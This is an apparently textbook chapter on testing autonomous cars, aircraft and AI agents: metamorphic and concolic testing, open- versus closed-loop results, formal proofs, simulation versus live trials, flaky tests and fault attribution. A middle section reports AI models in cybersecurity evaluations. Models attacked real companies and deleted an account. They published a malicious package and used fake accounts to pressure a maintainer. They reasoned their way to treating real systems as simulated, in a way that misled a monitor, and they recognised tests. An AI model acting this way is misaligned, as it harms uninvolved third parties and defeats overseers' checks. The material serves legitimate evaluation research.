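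Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, made such a comparison while preparing a larger experiment. They removed the colour from road images, which should not affect steering, and the angles from their three networks changed by no more than 0.006° on average. Mirroring an image gives a predictable change instead. If a network steers 4° left for the original, it should steer 4° right for the mirror image. (This assumes that nothing in the scene, such as the side of the road that people drive on, makes the two directions different.)

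The tester has to choose the relation to suit the layer being tested. Adding light fog to an image does not move the pedestrian, so the perceptual layer should still report a person in the same place. But the planning layer should slow the vehicle, so a test that required the same speed would penalise correct planning.

The altered image also has to affect the network as the real condition would. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried a standard fog formula that reproduced their simulator's fog images fairly well. They abandoned the formula because their steering network reacted far more strongly to its fog than to the simulator's. A metamorphic test with that formula might have produced failures that the simulated fog would not cause. Metamorphic tests can also miss failures, because a network passes if it gives the same wrong answer twice.

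### Search for inputs that cause failures

A gradient search usually finds a failure faster than random changes to an image do. The gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output, so a program can keep adjusting the image in the most damaging direction.

*DeepXplore* combined this with a simple oracle. It searched for images on which several networks trained for the same task disagreed, since at least one of them was then probably wrong. Starting from 2,000 road images and changing only the lighting, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three steering networks. The method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share, which is a weakness if they learned from the same data.

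Concolic testing instead works from the conditions inside the network. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic" because the tester runs an actual input and records as formulas the conditions that the input met. In Sun and colleagues' small example network, the first three neurons have the sums 4*a* + *b*, −2*b* and *b* − *a* for inputs *a* and *b*.

1. The tester runs the input *a* = 0, *b* = 1. The sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the first and third neurons are on and the second is off.
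2. The tool records this as three conditions: 4*a* + *b* ≥ 0, *b* > 0 and *b* ≥ *a*.
3. It reverses the third condition, to *a* > *b*, and keeps the other two.
4. A solver looks for the closest input that meets the new conditions. This lies just past *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5, so *a* = 0.51, *b* = 0.49 will do.
5. The tester runs the network on the new input and checks whether its final answer has changed.

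While the same neurons stay on, a ReLU network is a set of linear equations, which solvers handle quickly, but Sun and colleagues had to switch to a gradient search for very large networks. In *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, Hong, Yu and colleagues applied concolic testing to small image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind most language models. Their tool first tries to reverse the conditions that most influence the output. On a single-layer transformer, it found 67 cases in which changing one pixel changed the label, and 6 that required changing two. The tool reruns the model on every input it finds, which confirms the label changes, but few disturbances on a real road alter exactly one pixel.

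### Run the same networks in open and closed loop

All these methods judge one output at a time, but a car acts on thousands in a row. Ul Haq and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by running three steering networks from a public challenge through 90 simulated scenarios. They chose the scenarios so that every pair of settings, such as a curved road and snow, appeared together at least once.

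A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was less than 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the simulated car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

| Network | Passed both | Passed open loop only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Of the 194 scenarios that passed the open-loop test, 150 failed when the network was steering. In one scenario the error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Failing the open-loop test was much more informative, since 74 of the 76 scenarios that failed it also failed in closed loop. The two exceptions were on roads too short for the car to drift any further.

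The 2.5° limit may have been generous. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. This matches a car that travels straight ahead on a heading 2.5° off, but a car whose front wheels stay slightly turned keeps changing its heading. Ghalan and colleagues give a formula for the sideways drift in that case:

*y* = *v*²*T*²*δ* / 2*L*

Here *v* is the speed, *T* the time, *δ* the steering error in radians and *L* the distance between the axles. If *L* is 3 metres, a steady error of about 0.7° is enough to move the car a metre in 2.7 seconds. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the threshold, although Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving it did not change their conclusions.

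The formula also shows why an average error can be misleading. A steady 1° error moves this car about 1.5 metres sideways in 2.7 seconds. An error that swings between 5° left and 5° right every tenth of a second is five times as large on average, but moves the car only about 0.3 metres sideways because the swings largely cancel out.

The team also looked for conditions under which the open-loop test, which takes fewer resources, would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they had found no rule that predicted agreement more than 71% of the time.

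These early networks only steered, and the results were judged in a simulator. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with a real car, a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street. They degraded camera images in 41 ways and lidar data in 31, including rain, blur and missing regions. They applied these changes first to recordings and then, where the car's computers could keep up, to live sensor data as the car drove. The camera system was a steering network trained on 292,000 images. The lidar system had separate perception and planning modules, and found obstacles by grouping nearby points.

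Some disturbances that looked mild on the recordings caused lane departures or collisions on the street, while others sharply lowered scores on the recordings but had little visible effect on the driving. For lidar, the drop in perception quality was fairly consistent but only weakly predicted which disturbances would cause failures. The test covered only one short street without junctions, but the result agrees with the simulations.

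Better open-loop scores may close part of the gap. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered published results for driving systems tested in both open and closed loop, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. The traditional open-loop score measures the distance between the system's path and the human driver's. They report a correlation of −0.36 between this score and closed-loop driving across seven systems, but the seven results in their table give about −0.14. A useful error score should have a correlation close to −1, and with so few systems neither figure is clearly different from zero.

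A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It checks whether a planned four-second path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, so a system doesn't lose points just for choosing a safe path that differs from the human's. Some systems still ranked differently in closed loop. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and ranked third overall on NAVSIM, but came fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Eight systems are too few to show that the correlation would hold for a new design.

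Testers should check what a "simulation" score measures before relying on it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the first version of NAVSIM is an open-loop test, because the system plans only once and the other vehicles do not react. The second version adds a round of artificial images that depend on the first plan, which brings it closer to a closed loop. In November 2026, *Lao Siji* reported that longer training on recorded drives gave the lowest open-loop error among its related variants, but also added the most runs that scored zero because the car was at fault.

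### Weight perception errors by their effect on the plan

Average error can be just as misleading for a perceptual layer. Suppose ten people are near a road, and the tester measures the error in the system's estimate of each person's position.

In the first run, the system locates nine of the ten people exactly. The tenth stands half a metre inside the edge of the car's path, but the system locates that person one metre to the side, outside the path. The average error is 0.1 metres, but the planner treats the path as clear and the car hits the person. In the second run, all ten people are on a pavement 6 metres away, and the system locates each of them 2 metres too far away. The average error is 20 times as large, but the car drives exactly as it would have with perfect information.

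Planner-weighted metrics try to capture this difference. The tester runs the planner twice at the same moment, once with the objects that the system perceived and once with the true ones, and scores the perceptual layer by how far apart the two plans are. If the planner outputs a single path, the score can be the distance between the paths. If it gives probabilities, the tester can use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

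*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the probability of each action given the true objects, and *q* is its probability given the perceived ones. In the first run, the planner might give braking a probability of 0.9 with the true positions and 0.1 with the perceived ones. The score is then 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. In the second run, the two plans are the same, so the score is 0.

This score ranks the two runs correctly, but it depends on the planner. If the planner ignored pedestrians, the score would be 0 no matter how many the perceptual layer missed. The score can also be high when an error is harmless, for instance when a small error makes the car pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right and both sides are safe. It also covers only one moment at a time, so it cannot show whether the system would have corrected the error a second later.

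### Steer an aircraft down a runway

In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues at NASA tested a perception network as part of a system that steers an aircraft along a runway's centre line. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and a simple controller turns these estimates into rudder commands. To measure the network's effect on a whole run, the researchers connected the network and controller to a flight simulator and recorded the aircraft's largest distance from the line in each run.

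A NASA tool called SYSAI selected the test runs. It builds a statistical model of how the result depends on the test conditions, updates the model after each run, and uses it to pick the next one. It concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where runs are most informative. This takes far fewer runs than testing every combination of conditions.

In one experiment, the tool varied the brightness and contrast of the camera image over runs of 1,500 images each. Many of the degraded runs ended with the aircraft veering left onto the grass. In another, the researchers placed a black square of 10 pixels on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The square made little difference in most positions, but it could drastically worsen the steering when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

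The time of day also mattered. The training images came from 9 am, and the system performed well from then until about 1 pm, when its success rate fell sharply. He et al. suggest that the wing's shadow, which falls across the runway in the afternoon, causes the errors. This is plausible, but the light also changes in other ways after 1 pm. A metamorphic test could check the explanation by adding only the shadow to a 9 am image, since the shadow should not change the estimated position.

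The network did not cause every failed run. In one, the aircraft never left the start of the runway because its engine had run out of fuel.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification can show that a network has no failures on a precisely defined set of inputs, which a search for failures cannot do. It calculates what the network could output for any of those inputs. For a network in a control loop, the proof must also account for how each output changes the next input. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) notes that methods which follow this loop step by step usually give guarantees for seconds, not minutes or hours.

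Their own method has no time limit. For a car that follows another car, it works like this:

1. The researchers write a rule for which accelerations are allowed at each distance and closing speed. Full braking is always allowed, and anything else only under conditions that keep a collision avoidable.
2. They prove, from the equations of motion, that a car which always obeys the rule never hits the one in front.
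3. A verification tool checks that the network obeys the rule for every distance and speed the proof covers. If it does, the guarantee applies to the network too, for a journey of any length.

They also applied the method to steering and to aircraft collision avoidance, where they proved some scenarios safe and mapped the unsafe regions in others. The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. The car example assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed and that the network receives the correct distance and closing speed as numbers. If a camera misjudged the distance, the proof would not apply.

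Proofs about camera images are harder because each image contains thousands of numbers. Ghalan and colleagues reduced the problem to a single number, the strength of the visual degradation. At each point on a simulated route, they took a clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and considered every blend between the two. They then calculated how far the steering could change anywhere in that range. For one road, a single calculation covered 133 points in minutes. One network steered worst at a strength between the clear and the fully degraded image, which checking only the original images would have missed.

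Their networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons and controlled only the steering, at a constant 20 miles per hour. They had to be small because the calculation takes more computation as the network grows. The guarantee covers the steering output for these blended images, and does not directly prove that the car stays in its lane. To connect the two, the researchers used the drift formula with a time fitted to earlier simulated drives, which works out at about 1.85 seconds. If a steering error lasted longer than that, the car could leave its lane even though every image had passed the check.

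## Choose between simulation and live trials

Every test environment short of the open road replaces part of the system or its surroundings with a stand-in. For example, a drift time fitted to simulated drives is right for a real road only if the simulated car drifts as a real one does. Testers need to know which part was replaced, because passing a test provides no evidence about a layer that did not run.

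### What runs in each environment

Testers usually start with recordings and work towards the road, since each step costs more and puts more people at risk. For a self-driving car, the environments look like this:

| Environment | What really runs | What has a stand-in | What a result is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed logs | Any layer that can read the recording | The world, which does not react | That layer's separate outputs |
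| Software simulation | Planning, executive and procedural software, sometimes perception | Sensors, vehicle, road, other people | Decisions over a whole run, given the simulated input |
| Hardware in the loop | The same software on the car's own computers, sometimes with real sensors or brakes | Road, other people, most of the vehicle | The same decisions, plus timing and connections |
| Closed track | Every layer, in a real car | Other people, as dummies or hired drivers | Every layer, in staged situations |
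| Supervised live trial | Every layer, in real traffic | Nothing, until the safety driver takes over | Every layer, up to the takeover |
| Deployment | Every layer | Nothing | The whole system, in the conditions it happens to meet |

Software simulations vary the most in which layers they test. A simulator can render camera images for the perceptual layer to interpret, or it can skip that layer and give the planner a finished description of the scene. Li and colleagues skipped it when they tested four open-source driving systems. At the start of each cycle, their simulator gave the software the positions, speeds and traffic signals around the car, so the defects they found cannot be in the perceptual layer.

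Passes and failures are not equally informative here. If a car hits a pedestrian whose true position the simulator supplied, the perceptual layer cannot be to blame, because it never ran. If the car stops, the tester still doesn't know whether the cameras would have found the person. (The stand-in can be faulty too. A simulator that reports the pedestrian half a second late can cause a collision for which no layer of the car is responsible.)

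Supervised live trials have a different limitation. When the safety driver brakes, nobody finds out whether the car would have braked a moment later. Engineers can continue the scene in simulation from the moment of takeover, but the evidence from that point on is simulated.

Testers can run language-model agents in a similar range of environments. They can resume a recorded transcript, have another model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls, give the agent real machines on a closed network, or connect it to the internet, which is the only option that involves people who never agreed to take part.

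Cost and law also limit live trials. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *DeFT* that only 36 companies held permits to test self-driving cars with a safety driver in California, where most such testing takes place. Simulation needs no permit, fuel or insurance, and it can include collisions without hurting anyone.

### How far simulation and the track disagree

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same cases in a simulator and on a test track, using a real car controlled by the Apollo self-driving software. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

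The simulator therefore raised a fair number of false alarms, but these only wasted track time. The remaining 6.7% of the safe cases are more worrying, because a team that used the simulator to decide what to leave out would never have tested them on the track. The study was small, and its percentages apply to one car, one simulator and a few kinds of scenario.

*SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated drives, mentions that drones also behave differently in real and simulated tests, and that their behavior varies from one simulation to the next. Part of any measured gap between real and simulated tests may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

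### When the same test passes and fails

Huai and colleagues ran one scenario 20 times with the same version of Apollo. A stationary car blocked Apollo's lane, and another car was waiting at a red light. In 16 runs, Apollo drove round the obstacle and stopped well behind the waiting car. In the other four, it pulled up alongside the waiting car, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit it.

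Testers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same software. Huai and colleagues found that 187 of 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators, or about 3%, led to a collision in some runs but not in others. That share would be higher among dangerous scenarios alone, because the total presumably includes many that never led to a collision.

Other studies give very different rates. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites work by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator, were potentially flaky. Because the simulators and definitions differ, testers have to measure the rate on their own setup.

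The randomness can come from the simulator's graphics and physics, from the order in which threads run, or from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a lift controller that searches for good assignments partly at random, although its simulator is deterministic. Apollo's planner always produces the same output from the same input. But Apollo's modules run separately, so the planner reads its inputs at slightly different moments in each run, and the inputs differ.

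This explanation is a reason not to dismiss the four collisions as noise. The planner will repeat the decision that led to them whenever it receives the same input, which engineers can confirm by replaying the recorded messages. Messages arrive at varying times in a real car too. The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests when it built its dataset, which was reasonable for its purpose, but doing the same in a safety test would discard real failures.

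A scenario that fails 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing one run and a 51% chance of passing three in a row. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 15 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That rises to about 60 runs if the scenario fails 5% of the time, and 300 if it fails 1% of the time.

Confirming a repair takes more runs, because the tester knows the old failure rate only roughly. Four failures in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate between about 6% and 44%. If the rate was near the bottom of that range, the tester needs about 50 clean runs of the repaired software to be confident that anything has changed. Comparing two versions that both fail occasionally takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has raised the failure rate from 20% to 40%, a tester needs roughly 80 runs of each version.

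These calculations assume that one run does not affect the next. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends checking this with the turning point test, which counts the peaks and troughs in a series of results. For a driving scenario, the series could be the car's closest distance to another vehicle in each run. Twenty independent runs should have about 12 turning points, and far fewer would suggest something is drifting between runs, such as memory filling up. The remedy is to start every run from the same state.

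Repeating a test on one simulator will not expose a quirk that the simulator produces every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also points out that an automated search for failures can waste time refining flaky tests if it evaluates each one on a single simulator. Running the scenario on another simulator is an inexpensive check to make before booking a track.

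### What only a live trial shows

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified by the US Air Force so that experimental software can fly it. In December 2022, agents trained by machine learning flew it with safety pilots on board, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The flights tested whether commands that the agents had learned to give a simulated aircraft also worked on a real one. DARPA reported no major problems but did find some differences from the simulated results.

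Even in these live flights, the opponents and weapons were simulated. In 2023, the agents flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The safety pilots did not have to take over.

The flights are weaker evidence of reliability than they may appear. DARPA said its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so these were not 21 trials of the same system. Even with unchanged software and no failures, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about one flight in seven.

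Long and varied use can reveal behaviour that a short test misses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reviewed its Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before its staff used it more widely. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use inside the company. Anthropic had found it hard to test long runs on a network in that time.

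Live trials are hard to repeat because conditions change between runs, sometimes because of the trial itself. Traffic is never exactly the same twice, and if an agent deletes a record from a real website, the next run starts without that record. Testers therefore often have only one live run and try to reconstruct it in simulation, which works badly if the system behaves differently when it identifies its surroundings as simulated.

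### Models that recognise a test

Language models often discuss in their reasoning whether their surroundings are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simulation awareness from evaluation awareness. A model shows simulation awareness when it identifies its environment as simulated, and evaluation awareness when it identifies the task as a test of alignment, which is whether it acts as people intend and respects the limits they set.

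A model may behave worse in a test than it would in deployment if it thinks nobody real can get hurt, or better if it thinks testers are checking its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges each. They recorded whether each model tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise, and they searched its written reasoning for remarks about the test.

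OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it also stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it could behave quite differently on a real network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, the highest rate, and in fewer than 10% it stated that the results were fabricated. Simulation awareness is therefore a much weaker explanation for its score.

While working, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the test was for, it identified the purpose in 45%. The first figure may be too low, because models do not write down everything that influences them, and the second may be too high, because the question itself can make a model suspect a test. In its own report on Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

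Evaluation awareness appears to be rising, though not with every new model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview showed more of it than Opus 4.6. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found less unprompted evaluation awareness in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell a test from real use.

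A low rate of bad behaviour is therefore hard to interpret. In a separate test, UK AISI gave models a task in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none, but the institute was cautious about all its results because of growing evaluation awareness.

### Told it was a simulation

In 2026, Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as part of an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three such incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth. By then it had also searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

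All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find hidden information on another machine. The same outside company, Irregular, built all the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Its instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

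Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, it failed to find what it was looking for, came across the real company, and gained access to that company's data. In one of those runs, it deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. Early in its reasoning, the model acknowledged that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be unacceptable, but it then decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated.

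The other two incidents began when the exercise broke down. In one, the test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model looked for other targets, entered a real company's system, and stopped when it recognised the company. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times and searched for other routes, then entered a third party's system.

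### Configuration, reading and pursuit

These accounts suggest three possible causes: how people set up the test, how the model interpreted its situation, and how persistently it pursued the task.

The configuration contributed to the incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The failed exercises also left the models with no legitimate way to finish. When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had lost its target, but with a working way to end the task, the model gave up within four turns in every run.

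But the open connection does not explain why the models responded to it so differently. To examine how Mythos 5 had interpreted its situation, Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66% against 31%, while it was testing whether the internet was real.

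The false instruction gave the models a reason to start from the wrong assumption, but Mythos 5 became harder to correct as it went on. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model said they might in about 88% of answers soon after it committed to the upload, but in almost none by the time it published the package.

Opus 4.7 read the situation differently. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part.

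Anthropic then edited the records and let the models continue, to see which changes would alter their actions:

| Model | What Anthropic added | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of a real system | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | No uploads by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
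| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | 90% stopped if the reminder was the latest message, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was an established business | Actions against it hardly changed, from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | Actions against it fell to 23%, mostly reading public pages or data |

Correcting what Mythos 5 said about its surroundings did not change what it did, so a mistaken reading of those surroundings can't be the whole cause. Its persistence with the task mattered too. For Opus 4.7, the decisive question was whether it had permission, and it almost never raised that question by itself. Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in these experiments. The edited records still contain the model's earlier harmful actions, so the model may simply be carrying on in the same way.

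The reruns also cast doubt on an encouraging result. In July, Anthropic had pointed out that the research model, its most recent, stopped after recognising a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped in the original run just by chance.

### Anthropic's judgment and the objections to it

Anthropic changed its assessment twice in six weeks. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. In the September assessment, Anthropic identified these problems as recklessness and biased reasoning, which favours whatever lets the task continue. It also conceded that it should not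 have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic now considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment, because each model worked alone on its assigned task and none tried to hide its actions. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* put more weight on the configuration. It argued that the common supplier pointed to a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not to four separate model failures. This reasonably explains how the models reached the internet, but it is less convincing about what they did there, because a similar incident happened without any misconfiguration.

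In July 2026, UK AISI ran Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The test design played a part, because nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

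Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work. With 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm, but it still attacked in every run. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found in the model's reasoning favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they could not test this without access to the training data.

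Such reasoning can also mislead the test's oracle. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A check on whether an agent has left its test environment should therefore rely on network records rather than the agent's description of where it is.

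Newer Claude models did better in simulated versions of these incidents, but by how much depended heavily on the simulation:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, so that result is fairly reliable. We can infer little from the percentages about how often any of these models would attack someone in real use.

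XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why the newer models improved. Anthropic credits better training. It left some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training, which it now calls a mistake. A version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the newer models are also much better at recognising an alignment test, so the improvement may be partly an effect of the testing.

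Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the training changed behaviour, because both versions came from the same earlier checkpoint. But the scores come from simulated scenarios that the better-behaved version might have recognised as tests, so the comparison doesn't settle the dispute. Until someone can separate the two explanations, it is safer to build test environments that prevent harm however the model behaves, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) recommends.

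### What official rules require

Rules for weapons and vehicles allow simulated evidence but generally require other evidence as well. Section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production. Under the statute, an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing.

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires developers of autonomous weapons to verify the hardware and software and test the system under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. After later changes to the system, they must run regression tests, repeating earlier tests to check that the safety features still work. The directive does not set a number of test hours or a balance between simulated and live trials, so testers have to justify both.

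UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers use simulation to support their safety case, particularly for situations that are hard to create on a track or a road. Manufacturers must show that the simulator is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to show that any simulation they rely on is credible. The evidence has to cover the layers being tested. If simulated and real stopping distances agree, the simulator probably models the brakes well, but its camera images could still be far easier to interpret than real images of a wet street at night.

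## List the faults that could explain a failure

Faults in different layers can produce the same failure. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) lists faults from Apollo's development history, including a perception fault and a planning fault that both led to collisions. Attribution is the judgment that a particular layer or combination of layers caused a failure. A tester who makes that judgment before listing the possible faults can easily repair a layer that was working.

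### Why the faulty layer can look healthy

An error in one layer often becomes visible only in a later one. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes an Apollo bug in which the car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle despite having room to overtake. The prediction module had wrongly forecast that the vehicle ahead would get in the way, and the planner responded reasonably to that forecast, although the resulting behavior looks like the work of an overcautious planner. Even a tester who suspects the right module has a lot to search, since Apollo's prediction module contains over 29,000 lines of code.

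A single fault can also set off alarms in everything that depends on the faulty part. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports this in driverless shuttles and handles it with a graph of which parts depend on which. When one part raises an alarm, the software ignores alarms from the parts downstream. This points engineers towards the original fault, but it could hide an unrelated downstream fault until they repair the upstream one.

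Later layers can pass an error on or mask it. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that when a car is moving forward, missing an obstacle behind it matters far less than missing one ahead. But the same fault could make the car miss an obstacle ahead on the next drive.

Engineers sometimes tune a later layer to compensate for an error in an earlier one. Suppose a detector reports pedestrians 2 metres farther away than they are, and engineers have set the planner to stop 2 metres early, so the car stops in the right place. If someone then repairs the detector, the car stops 2 metres too soon, and the planner appears to have developed a fault although nobody has changed it.

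*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) notes that planning errors accumulate in closed loop. The effect of one error can also cause another. If a car detects a pedestrian late and brakes hard, its nose dips, and the tilted camera may lose sight of the pedestrian. The trace would show hard braking followed by a missed detection. A tester who looked only at those few seconds might blame the braking instead of the late detection that led to it.

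A brief perception error can cause a failure after the error itself has ended. In one simulated run in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost the detection for a few frames, and planned a new trajectory without accounting for the person. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it could not avoid a collision. The pedestrian was back on the object list at the moment of impact, so a tester who checked the list only then would have missed the error.

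To judge a later layer fairly, the tester has to compare its output with the input it actually received. *MoDitector* (2025), which presents a tool for testing individual driving modules, checks whether a planned trajectory would hit any object that the earlier modules had detected. If the perceptual layer missed a pedestrian, the tool does not count a path through that spot as a planning error. For the control module, it measures how closely the car's movement follows the plan. The tool also filters out errors that occur long before the end of a run, on the grounds that they have less effect on the result. That is often true, but the filter could discard an early error that gradually led to the failure.

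### Two explanations for the same 20 collisions

Suppose a tester runs one scenario 100 times and the car hits a pedestrian in 20 of the runs. The traces of all 20 collisions show that the perceptual layer detected the pedestrian late and the procedural layer sent the brake command late. Two very different situations could produce these traces.

In case A, the car had enough room to absorb either delay but not both, so correcting either layer prevents all 20 collisions.

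In case B, either delay alone was enough to cause a collision, and both occurred in the same 20 runs. Correcting only one layer prevents none of the collisions, because the other layer's delay still causes them.

| Layers corrected | Collisions prevented in case A | Collisions prevented in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual only | 20 | 0 |
| Procedural only | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

To reduce this table to one score per layer, a team could use the Shapley value, a common method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. The tester considers every order in which the layers could be corrected, counts the additional collisions that each correction prevents, and averages each layer's counts. (Shaw and colleagues describe SHAP, a tool named after the Shapley value that scores how much each input feature contributed to a model's output.)

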